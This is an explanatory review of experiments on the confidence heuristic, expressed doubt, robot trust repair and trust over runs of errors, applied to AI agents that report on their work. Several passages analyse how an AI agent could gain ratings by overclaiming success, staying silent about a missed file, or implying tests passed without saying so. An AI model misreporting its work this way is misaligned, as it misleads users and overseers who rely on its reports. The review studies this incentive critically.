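When people can't judge an answer directly, they often go by how sure its source sounds. Price and Stone's *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) named this tendency the *confidence heuristic*. In each of three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. The students tended to prefer the adviser whose estimates were overconfident over the one whose estimates were reasonably well calibrated.

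They may have had a better reason than the name suggests. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the two advisers always predicted the same direction. If the moderate one gave a stock a 65% chance of rising, the other gave it 80%. Suppose 65 of 100 such stocks rise. The adviser who said 80% was closer to the outcome for those 65 and further from it for the other 35. Anyone who counts which adviser was closer on each stock will think this one better, although the larger misses make the average squared error slightly worse (0.25, compared with 0.23 for the moderate adviser).

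An agent that usually succeeds could benefit in the same way from reporting every task as complete. Its reports would usually be right, and an agent that reported more cautiously would seem needlessly timid whenever the task succeeded.

### Answers that voice doubt

Small changes in an AI's wording can greatly change whether people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared many phrases and found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm completely sure it's" 92% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. The phrase "I would answer it's" expresses no particular confidence, yet people relied on it 68% of the time. They seem to treat an answer without a warning as fairly confident, which would also make them more likely to trust an agent's report that leaves out a failure.

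The effect is much smaller when people see a full answer and can check it. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft Copilot responses, with links to sources. Four of the eight answers were wrong. For two groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). Participants could use any other resources, but nobody told them which answers were right.

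| | AI, no doubt | AI, first-person doubt | AI, general doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

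First-person doubt lowered people's wish to use the system by about a third of a point, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". But it also raised the share of correct answers by almost nine percentage points. It did not significantly affect how trustworthy people thought the system was, as measured by its ability, benevolence and integrity. General doubt did not significantly affect any of these measures compared with no doubt.

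In an exploratory analysis, the gain in accuracy seems to come from questions that the AI got wrong. In the first-person group, people answered 52.0% of these correctly when the AI expressed doubt and 43.6% when it didn't. People without the AI did better still, answering 64.7% of them correctly. When the AI was right, its doubt reduced correct answers only from 92.2% to 89.2%.

Kim, Liao and colleagues assigned the doubts at random, so, like a standing disclaimer that the system makes mistakes, the doubts also gave no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the system was wrong half the time, which made almost any extra checking worthwhile. If the system were right 95% of the time, random doubts would mostly prompt users to check correct answers, with very little benefit to offset the small loss of goodwill.

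If an AI system expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong, its doubts should be more useful and may not reduce trust at all. Kim, Liao and colleagues cite an experiment by Radensky and colleagues in which accurate signals of confidence from a conversational music recommender increased trust the most, without encouraging people to rely on the recommender too much.

The first-person wording may have had more effect because more people took it to be about the AI itself. About 21% of those who saw it attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw the general wording. The second group more often thought that the question was hard or the sources conflicted. If the same applies to agents, "I couldn't update the billing file" will reduce users' goodwill toward an agent more than "The billing file is locked", but it may also make them more careful with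 the rest of the work.

An agent that admits failure delivers nothing for that part of the job, whereas a doubtful answer may still be right. Users' ratings at delivery may therefore fall further after an admitted failure than they did in this experiment.

### When a confident source proves wrong

People often reverse their preference after they learn the outcome. In one experiment from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), described by The Psychologist, people compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible.

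The mistake was unrelated to the accident, so people were using it to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy only until they have evidence about how well the two match. After that, people judge a source by whether it was justified in believing what it said.

Sah and colleagues tested the effect of learning the outcome more directly. In their second experiment, 377 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of five strangers from photographs. Each participant received estimates from a fictional adviser who was right about all five strangers or wrong about all five. The adviser was also either confident (about 95% sure on average) or hesitant (about 30% sure). One group learned how accurate the adviser was after each photograph, and another never did. Participants then rated the adviser's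 credibility on a scale that combined competence, reliability, trust and liking:

| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| The adviser was always right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |

Confidence raised the adviser's rating by 0.34 points when participants got no feedback, but lowered it by 0.59 when they knew the adviser was always wrong. Errors lowered the rating more than confidence did, since even the hesitant adviser scored 1.29 points lower when wrong than when right. Candor is therefore unlikely to make up for repeated failures in an agent's ratings.

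Among accurate advisers, hesitant ones were rated only 0.14 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment with 184 people did find a significant difference, of 0.33 points. Sah and colleagues suggest that people in that experiment may have attributed some of the hesitant adviser's success to luck.

The table also suggests that an adviser who is always wrong gets a higher average rating by sounding confident than by sounding hesitant, as long as fewer than about 37% of listeners discover the errors. The exact figure depends on this experiment's extreme conditions, in which advisers made five errors in a row. But it shows why an overclaiming agent could keep its advantage in average ratings even if a fair number of users caught it.

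Vullioud, Clément and colleagues suggest in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that misplaced confidence backfires because a confident speaker commits to a message, and so risks a loss, often of reputation, if it turns out to be unreliable. That risk gives listeners a reason to believe the message. Someone who says "I think all 15 files are done" has committed to less than someone who says "All 15 files are done and tested", and should lose less if a file is missing.

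This explanation works less well for software. If users never check an agent's work, a false claim has no consequences for the agent, so its confident wording gives them little reason to believe it. Users who respond to the wording anyway are applying a rule that makes more sense with people, who usually have to live with their reputations.

### When overconfidence goes unpunished

The penalty disappears most obviously when people have to pay to check. A third group in the weight-guessing experiment could buy feedback about the adviser's accuracy on the next photograph for one lottery ticket, when a perfect estimate could earn at most two. Out of five opportunities, people with a hesitant adviser bought feedback 1.58 times on average, compared with 0.63 times for those with a confident adviser. The two advisers' credibility ratings no longer differed significantly, but people gave the confident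 adviser's estimates more weight (0.77 compared with 0.54, where 1 means adopting the advice completely).

Users are less likely to check a confident report than one that mentions a problem, which makes them less likely to catch overclaims by themselves. They may also scrutinize a candid agent more than one that overclaims, and so find more of its other mistakes.

People may also lower their ratings of an overconfident source without following its advice any less. When feedback was free, participants gave more weight to accurate advisers' estimates than to inaccurate ones' (0.82 compared with 0.53). The advisers' confidence made no significant difference to that weight, even when the advisers were always wrong, although participants rated the overconfident adviser lower than the hesitant one. Sah and colleagues note that the weight of advice may be a less reliable measure than the ratings,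 or may reflect influences that people don't notice.

People may not penalize small exaggerations, even after they learn the outcome. Price and Stone gave their students feedback on the advisers' performance, and the students still preferred the overconfident one. Sah and colleagues think this may be because the gap in confidence was only 15 points, compared with about 65 in their own experiments. The students also had no money at stake and made no predictions of their own, so they had less reason to pay attention. Users might likewise not penalize an agent that describes a quick look as a "thorough review", even if they later find an error.

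How a source expresses confidence also matters. *Sidestepping the pitfalls of overconfidence with plausible deniability* (Roddel, 2018) describes research that compares confident words with confident body language. People can get the benefits of seeming confident without the penalty for overconfidence if they can plausibly deny having claimed anything. An agent's written report has no body language, but a cheerful summary that implies the tests passed without saying so might work similarly. The user may believe they passed and have no false sentence to point to afterward.

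Finally, listeners need to be able to compare a source's confidence with its accuracy, which is harder than noticing either one. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments with adults and children aged 5 and 6. Both groups gave more credit to confident sources and to accurate ones, but only the adults discredited sources whose confidence didn't match their accuracy.

### Faulty robots that people like

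In some experiments, people seem to like a robot more after it fails. Papers on these experiments often cite the *pratfall effect*, a finding from the 1960s that a highly capable person can become more attractive after a blunder, perhaps because it makes them seem more human. If the effect applied to machines, admitting an error might make users like an agent more.

In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had 45 people talk to a small humanoid robot called Nao and build things from Lego on its instructions. For 21 of them, the robot made eight errors in about 12 minutes. For example, it repeated one sentence six times and couldn't close its hand on a piece the participant held out. Participants rated the faulty robot as more likable than the faultless one (4.30 versus 3.93 out of 5). They did not rate it as significantly less intelligent, and several described its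 mistakes as funny or friendly.

The difference in liking was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and liking was one of three ratings that the researchers compared. The errors also had almost no consequences for participants, since nobody needed the Lego models. More importantly, the description of the robot's behavior doesn't mention it admitting any error. Even if the result is reliable, it is evidence that people can like a machine after seeing it fail, but not that they like one that admits its errors.

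In Salem, Eyssel and colleagues' *To Err is Human(-like)* (2013), the errors did affect the task. A Honda humanoid robot told 62 people where to put nine kitchen items. It either kept still, made gestures that matched its words, or made gestures that didn't match about half the time, such as pointing down while saying "up there".

| | Speech only | Matching gestures | Partly mismatched gestures |
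|---|---|---|---|
| Likability (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Would like to live with the robot (1–5) | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Items in the wrong place or left out | 2.8% | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| Participants' rating of their own competence (1–5) | 4.60 | 4.67 | 4.05 |

People liked the robot with mismatched gestures best, although they made about four times as many mistakes with it. They also rated themselves as less competent, so some may have blamed themselves instead of the robot. A few thought it was being "cheeky" or trying to fool them. Its lead in likability was statistically significant only against the motionless robot, and people may have liked it more partly because it moved. The fairest test of the errors is the comparison with the robot whose gestures matched, because both robots moved, and that difference was not statistically significant.

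Liking a robot is also different from trusting it. Mirnig and colleagues summarize an experiment by Ragni and colleagues in which people competed with a robot at reasoning and memory tasks. Participants enjoyed the game more when the robot made errors, but considered it less competent and less reliable. Mirnig and colleagues also summarize a 2015 experiment by Salem and others, in which people rated a robot that behaved correctly as more trustworthy than a faulty one. Humanoid Guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* describes a more recent study of young men, in which reported trust fell when a Pepper robot made conversational errors.

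Someone who delegates work to an agent is more like the people whose kitchen items ended up in the wrong place than the people who laughed at the Nao robot. They need the work done, and even if they find a failure endearing, they still have to fix the file. A high likability rating would therefore be weak evidence that they will trust the agent's next report.

### Separating the failure from its admission

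A study that compares an admitted failure with a success can't show what the admission cost, because the two cases differ in both the outcome and the report. Here are some invented ratings from users whose agent had to update the billing file:

| What happened | Rating at delivery | Rating once the user knows the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent updated the file | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| It missed the file and said so | 3.0 | 3.0 |
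| It missed the file and said nothing, but a separate test flagged the problem at once | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| It missed the file and reported success, and the user found out later | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The admitted failure seems to lower ratings by 1.5 points compared with success. But users who got the same bad news from a separate test were slightly less satisfied, so in this example users disliked the failure and gave the agent a little credit for mentioning it. Compared with the false report, the admission is rated 1.5 points lower at delivery and 1.0 point higher later. A company that collected ratings only at delivery could easily mistake its users' dislike of an unfinished file for a dislike of honesty.

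The experiments on expressing doubt avoid this problem. Kim, Liao and colleagues used the same answers with and without doubt, so expressing doubt must itself have reduced people's desire to use the system. Sah and colleagues likewise compared confident and hesitant advisers who made the same errors. But one experiment concerned an AI search engine and the other a supposed human adviser, so the drawback of expressing doubt in the first and its benefit in the second can't simply be added up.

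For outright failures, the closest comparisons come from two online surveys about robots, which Mirnig and colleagues summarize. Lee and colleagues (2010) found that a service robot's mistake greatly lowered people's ratings of both the robot and the service. The ratings improved if the robot tried to make up for the mistake, for example by apologizing or offering a refund. Brooks and colleagues (2016) found that people rated a failing robot less negatively if it asked a person for help or tried another approach. How much this helped depended on the task and on how serious and risky the failure was.

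Both surveys suggest that acknowledging a failure, at least with a remedy, is better than carrying on as if nothing had happened. They don't show the effect of an admission alone, because an apology, a refund or a second attempt gives people more than an admission. The failures were also visible, so a silent robot wasn't hiding anything, whereas an agent that doesn't mention a file it missed may keep its user satisfied for weeks. To measure how that silence affects ratings, researchers would have to give several groups of users the same work with the same file missing, vary the agent's report, and ask for ratings both at delivery and after everyone has learned about the missing file.

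## What apologies, explanations, denials and promises do after a machine error

When a user discovers that an agent updated only 14 of 15 files, the agent can still try to win back the user's trust, whatever it first reported. Researchers call this *trust repair*. Most of their experiments use robots, and most test an apology, an explanation, a denial or a promise.

Esterwood and Robert, in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human-robot interaction), counted how often each response had restored trust in experiments published by 2022. Here are their counts, with examples of what an agent might say:

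| Response | Example | How it should restore trust | Results by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I missed the billing file." | Regret and accepted blame suggest that the system will try to do better | Worked in three studies, failed in two, did harm in one |
| Explanation | "Another program had locked the file." | Knowing the cause helps the user predict when it will recur | Worked in one, failed in five |
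| Denial | "I did update it. Something else must have changed it back." | A user who believes it has no reason to trust the system less | Worked in one, failed in one |
| Promise | "I'll check for locked files next time." | It gives the user a reason to expect better work | Worked in one, failed in one |

The counts leave out experiments whose results depended on something else, such as timing. Seven of the 22 studies in the review also combined several responses, so it is hard to tell which one had the effect.

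### How much repairs help on average

The 2025 meta-analysis mentioned earlier, also by Esterwood and Robert, pooled 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Hindi reports that repairs had a statistically significant effect on trust, but Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Apologies and explanations worked best.

The meta-analysis compared each repair with no repair. This matters because trust often recovers on its own, as people calm down or the robot does its next job well. Measuring trust only before and after an apology would count this recovery as part of the apology's effect. If another group sees the same error but gets no apology, the difference in trust between the groups shows what the apology added. The comparison can also reveal that a repair helped even though trust stayed low, because trust might have been lower still without it.

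A small effect could explain much of the disagreement between studies. If a repair raises trust by 0.2 standard deviations, which statisticians conventionally call a small difference, a randomly chosen person who heard a repair would trust the robot more than a randomly chosen person who didn't only about 56% of the time. The studies in the meta-analysis had an average of 171 participants. A study of that size, divided evenly between a repair and no repair, would detect a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. That could be why explanations failed in five of six early experiments but were still among the best responses in the pooled results.

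### Apologies

*AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews research from 2020 to 2023 on apologies by AI systems. It describes three functions of an apology: to soothe the recipient's feelings, to show that the offender accepts the standard it broke, and to pass on information that can help the recipient decide how far to trust the offender in future.

Harland and colleagues list twelve components of an apology and illustrate them with a café server who looks at a phone and spills coffee on a customer's book. The server can say sorry, accept the blame, acknowledge the damage, explain what happened, resolve to put the phone away, offer to replace the book and then replace it. An explanation and a promise can both be parts of an apology on this list, so two experiments on "apologies" may test quite different statements.

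Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, combined a spoken apology with a facial expression. In their laboratory, 30 university students worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modeled on construction work. In one, it fetched foam blocks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face, then failed. It then showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. These are the students' average trust ratings, out of 100:

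| When students rated their trust | Fetching blocks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| Before working with the robot | 65.3 | – |
| After a success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After a failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the apology, students regained 44% of the trust they had lost when the robot failed to fetch a block, and 38% of what they had lost when it failed at counting. In the fetching task, though, that was enough to return their trust to its level before they had worked with the robot at all.

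The students' liking for the robot recovered more fully than their confidence in its work. In the fetching task, their ratings of its warmth returned to the high 70s after the apology. Their ratings of its competence fell to the low 50s after the failure and recovered only to the low 60s. Harland and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an apology also restored people's liking for a machine but did less for their view of its intelligence.

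Every student in Naderi and colleagues' experiment heard the apology, so the 44% and 38% include any trust that would have returned without it. The students also answered the same questions many times in one session, and they may have guessed that the sad face was supposed to raise their ratings.

Some participants' trust also moved in the opposite direction to the average. In Naderi and colleagues' experiment, trust fell further after the first apology among the five students with the most negative attitudes to robots. Several of them said that on a noisy, hurried building site, immediate action would be more useful than an apology. Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf similarly found that people generally inclined to trust were more receptive to apologies. But the apology in Naderi and colleagues' experiment did not raise trust among the five most optimistic students either, and groups of five are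 too small to show whether attitudes to robots affect how people respond to apologies.

*Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (Konopka and Wiesche, 2025) compared repair strategies with no repair after a conversational AI system misunderstood the user or failed to understand at all. An apology and an explanation each raised trust compared with no repair, but asking the user for help did not. An illustration from TU Dortmund words the request as "Could you please point out where I made an error?" This leaves the user to do the checking and suggests that the system can't find its own mistakes.

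### Explanations

If the agent missed the billing file because another program had locked it, the user can still trust the agent with files that nothing else is using. An explanation that applies equally to every job doesn't help the user decide which jobs to check.

This may be one reason for the mixed results in *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), an experiment which asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot that had made three kinds of error. In the written scenarios, the chatbot gave a user called Alice the wrong time for a reservation, suggested stereotypically female careers to her, or cited an article that didn't exist. A *rote* apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and the correction. An *empathic* apology also acknowledged the effect of the error, and an *explanatory* one gave its cause.

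People preferred explanatory apologies overall, followed by empathic ones, but their preferences depended on the error:

| Error | Explanation | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | The chatbot had not allowed for a time zone difference | The explanatory apology, by a clear margin |
| Biased career advice | Its training data contained stereotypes | The empathic apology; the explanatory one did not significantly beat the rote one |
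| Invented article | It generates answers from patterns without checking them | No significant preference |

Alice can use the time zone explanation to work out which answers to check. The explanation for the invented article doesn't help her do this, because it would apply equally to the chatbot's next answer, including the replacement article it offers her.

About 12% of the people who rejected an explanatory apology objected that it made excuses or shifted the blame, and about 19% thought it contained unnecessary information. Some people who chose a rote apology just liked that it was short.

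Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people preferred, not how much they trusted the chatbot afterward. Every version began with some form of "I'm sorry" and ended with a successful correction, and the user, Alice, thanked the chatbot for it. So the results can't show whether an apology is better than none, or whether people would care about its wording if the error remained.

An experiment with a firefighting game does measure the effect on trust. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play alongside a robot that helped them put out fires. Halfway through, the robot refused a request for help and didn't come for 30 seconds. It told half the players only "I'm busy", and told the others that it first had to help someone leave the building. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game:

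| When players rated their trust | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Players who heard the explanation regained 98% of the trust they had lost, compared with 51% for the others. About half of the lost trust can therefore return without an explanation once a robot starts helping again. That is more than the 44% regained after the apology in Naderi and colleagues' fetching task, although the experiments are too different to compare directly.

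The explanation looks less useful on a second measure, a longer trust questionnaire that players answered before and after the game. Average trust fell by 5.8 points out of 100 with the explanation and 6.4 points without it. "I'm busy" is also a curt answer, so it may have done more damage than saying nothing. The robot had refused for a good reason, which made the refusal easier to explain than an ordinary mistake.

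### Denials

A denial can protect trust if people still have some doubt, as the experiment with the company accused of bribery suggested. Esterwood and Robert point out that most robot experiments leave little doubt, because participants see the robot go wrong. In their review, the experiment in which a denial worked used audio recordings, and the one in which it failed used video. They suggest that the audio left people more room to imagine another cause.

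In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025), participants in an online hospital simulation made 60 decisions about whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it by hand. The robot had a 25% chance of failing when it worked by itself. When it failed, a system administrator reported the error and the robot gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

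Mangalindan and colleagues then used participants' choices to fit a model in which a person's trust is either high or low at any moment. They estimated how likely it was to change after each kind of message:

| Message after a failure | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Short explanation, such as mixed-up room numbers | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation, including how staff were fixing the problem | 74% | 10% |
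| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Denial, such as blaming an absent recipient | 88% | 0% |

Denials preserved high trust best but did not restore low trust. By these estimates, more than about 42% of people must already trust the robot for a denial to leave more of them trusting it than a long explanation would. A successful delivery worked better than any message, turning low trust into high trust 21% of the time, about twice as often as a long explanation did.

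These estimates come from only 16 people, and the experiment lacked a group that received no message. Participants also couldn't check whether a robot's denial was true, such as a claim that nobody had been there to receive the medicine. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denials to deceive people or to shift blame when the robot is at fault.

Other results on denials conflict. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) reports that a robot in a game could repair trust by denying its mistake, justifying it or promising to do better. But *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes research in which apologies that accepted blame led to more trust than denials, which were sometimes worse than no attempt at repair. Sebo and colleagues' robot, which denied a mistake it had just admitted, also earned less trust than one that apologized.

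### Promises

A promise is a request that the user judge the system by its future work instead of its last job. Thomas's *Robots who goof* describes an early experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which people rated robots that made promises higher on integrity and benevolence than robots that apologized. They rated robots that denied the error lowest on both.

The delivery robots' promises did less well. "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again" gives no reason to think anything has changed. One of the long explanations also said the problem wouldn't recur, but it added that a staff member had cleaned the robot's camera lens. Each trial also had a robot with a different name, so participants had little reason to think one robot's promise applied to the next.

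A promise may also make the next failure worse. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, Nesset, Romeo and colleagues studied robots that failed repeatedly, including some that had promised to improve. *WSM-Aware HRI* summarizes this line of research as showing that trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler repairs. For an AI agent, the risk depends partly on memory. An agent that starts each session with no record of the last one can't keep a promise to check for locked files unless someone has saved it as an instruction.

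### Why the results conflict

Chance and differences in wording explain some of the disagreement, but the experiments also differ in what went wrong. Esterwood and Robert found only one study that examined severity, and it found that explanations worked less well after more serious failures. They warn that studies in which repairs failed may have used worse errors. Errors that seem similarly serious can also affect trust differently. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, how angry participants would be and how likely they would be to stop using the chatbot did not differ significantly across the three errors. But participants were more willing to trust its next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented article or the biased advice.

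Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether a machine should accept blame. *WSM-Aware HRI* describes research that favors accepting it, but Webb and colleagues cite an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot restored the most trust by attributing its failure to outside causes. Ashktorab and colleagues cite work by Kim and Song that may reconcile these results. In that work, humanlike agents restored more trust by accepting blame, while machinelike agents restored more by blaming circumstances. People may expect a humanlike agent to take responsibility but find it informative when a machinelike agent points to an outside cause. Appearance seems to matter, but not always in the same way. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that apologies, denials and promises all led to lower integrity ratings when they came from a humanlike robot instead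 of a machinelike one.

Users also differ in how closely they attend to a message. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) tries to explain the conflicting results, and Mangalindan and colleagues use it to distinguish detailed messages from simple ones that people can process quickly. Participants in their experiment had to count medicine as well as supervise robots. Users this busy might notice only that the robot had apologized, but they might get more out of a long explanation if they had more time.

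In the best-known experiment on timing, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested apologies and promises from a robot that had led people to the wrong place and later guided them in a simulated emergency. Later accounts of the result differ. Esterwood and Robert write that attempts to repair trust worked better soon after the error than after a delay. Webb and colleagues write that fewer people followed the robot out of the building when it attempted the repair after the violation than when it did so "during". The original experiment appears to have found that repairs worked when the robot made them as it next asked people to trust it, but not when it made them immediately after its mistake. If so, an apology may help most when the user is about to decide whether to rely on the machine again.

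That would not justify delaying an admission. An agent could wait to apologize until the user offers it another job, but the user needs to know about the missing file before relying on the first job. Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* that communicating a failure is important for appropriate trust whatever the timing. It also matters when researchers measure trust. In Webb and colleagues' game, the explanation made little difference just after the refusal but a large one by the end.

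Finally, some machines fix the error, while others only apologize or explain. In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, compensation was the most effective repair. It raised trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again, and it reduced their discomfort. Ashktorab and colleagues' chatbot always corrected its error, so people were choosing between ways of introducing a correct answer. An agent that only apologizes leaves the user with the same work as before, so when an agent apologizes and then updates the billing file, the user may be responding mostly to the update.

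### Errors the user already knows about

In most of these experiments, participants knew about the error before the machine responded to it. The students in Naderi and colleagues' study had seen the robot fail and lowered their ratings before it apologized. The administrator had told participants about the failed deliveries, and Alice had pointed out the chatbot's mistakes herself. The experiments therefore test how a machine responds to an error people already know about. An agent that admits in its first report that it missed a file may be telling the user something they would not otherwise have learned.

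This changes the comparison with silence, since an agent that hides a failure can keep its user's trust until someone discovers the failure. In Naderi and colleagues' fetching task, trust rose 8.6 points, from 57.0 after the visible failure to 65.6 after the apology. But if the failure had stayed hidden and trust had remained at its level after the success, an admission with an apology that brought trust to 65.6 would have lowered it by 10.9 points. The same apology would therefore seem to help in an experiment where users saw the failure and do harm in one where they didn't, although the higher trust before the second apology would rest on a false belief.

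The experiments may also underestimate what an agent gains by admitting a hidden failure, because an apology for an error that everyone has already seen is only weak evidence of honesty. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) found that people rated robots that showed awareness of their failures higher than robots that seemed unaware of them. This suggests that people value a machine's ability to recognize its errors, but it doesn't show how much credit they would give it for revealing an error they had missed.

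The machine has to detect such an error before it can reveal it. Harland and colleagues say that researchers have done little to build the abilities an apologizing system would need, including recognizing when an apology is due, explaining the cause and correcting the problem. They also call for more attention to long-term outcomes. A real agent can overlook an error or apologize for correct work. Neither happens in experiments with scripted failures, because the researchers decide in advance when the machine will fail and what it will say.

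## How trust changes over a run of successes and failures

An agent that someone uses every day will fail many times, and each failure can change how much the user trusts its next report. To study this, researchers measure trust repeatedly while a system succeeds and fails on a schedule they control. Most of these experiments take place in one sitting, so a "slow" recovery of trust may mean a few minutes.

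### A betting game

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet on a simulated question-answering system. On each of 60 questions, a participant saw the system's answer and its stated confidence, judged whether the answer was correct, and staked up to 10 cents on that judgment. The participant then learned whether the answer was right and won or lost money. The researchers made up the questions, so nobody could already know the answers or look them up.

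The system's confidence was normally a good guide to whether its answer was correct. It answered about 70% of questions correctly, with confidence of 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. A control group saw 60 of these normal questions. Another group saw ten, then five that the system answered wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal ones.

People who saw the five confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They also judged the system's answers less accurately, winning 78% of their bets compared with 89%. Their bets stayed low after the system returned to normal.

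Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. The bets and wins below come from the last 20 questions, long after the errors had ended, while the earnings run from question 19 onward:

| Confident errors | Average bet | Bets won | Earnings per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
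| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

By the end, people who had seen five confident errors had relearned to tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well as people who had seen none, but they still bet 1.5 cents less. Someone who wins 90% of bets gains an average of 0.8 cents for every cent staked, so betting less cost them money. This report calls such reluctance to act on the system's answers undertrust.

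A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. The estimated drop was 0.5 cents, about a third of the 1.4-cent drop after five errors, so one error may still have done harm that was too small for the experiment to detect.

Another group saw five correct answers given with only 10% to 40% confidence. These answers reduced bets less than the confident errors did, but earnings fell almost as far. Participants earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 in the control group. An agent that understates its success may likewise keep most of its users' trust while wasting their time.

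Confident errors in one subject also lowered trust in the other. When the system made such errors only in math or only in trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other. If users treat agents the same way, someone who catches an agent overstating its test results will also trust what it says about their email less.

### Why a confident error is not quite an overclaim

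A confident error resembles an overclaim because both give the user unjustified assurance, which the user discovers only afterward. The resemblance is close even though confidence was expressed as a percentage, because every answer with more than 55% confidence had been right until the confident errors began. Participants could therefore treat high confidence much as an agent's user treats a report that a task is done.

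But the system in the game never reported on its own work. It gave its best guess and an estimate of how likely it was to be right. A source that is 90% sure should be wrong one time in ten, so a single confident error doesn't prove that the estimate was inaccurate. An agent that says it updated a file it never opened, however, has made a false report.

Participants therefore had little reason to see the errors as lies. Discovering that an AI falsely claimed success could reduce trust more than a confident error does, and the finding about a single error may not apply to that case. The size of the drop after five confident errors in a row may also not apply to ordinary use, because most users of agents are unlikely to see a run that bad.

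### Runs of errors from current AI

Nobody seems to have repeated the betting game with a current AI assistant. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) mention it in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* as an example of research on simple recommendations, and consider it unclear how far such research extends to generative AI.

In one experiment, 577 US adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

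If the tool kept failing at the same rate, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. People bid less than this at every failure rate, and were most cautious about the most reliable tool. They had to write their own instructions for it, so some may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool. Still, their reliance fell gradually as they saw more failures.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with real language models. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the participant, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant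 about a question they had been unsure of.

In one experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. In another, they didn't. Here is how many adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question:

| The advisor's record | Participants learned the right answers | Participants did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

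Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference to whether people followed the advisor's next suggestion. With feedback, people relied less on an advisor that was always wrong, although it still persuaded most of them. It persuaded fewer people when the last question was one that participants had answered correctly and confidently: 21% of those who got feedback and 48% of those who didn't.

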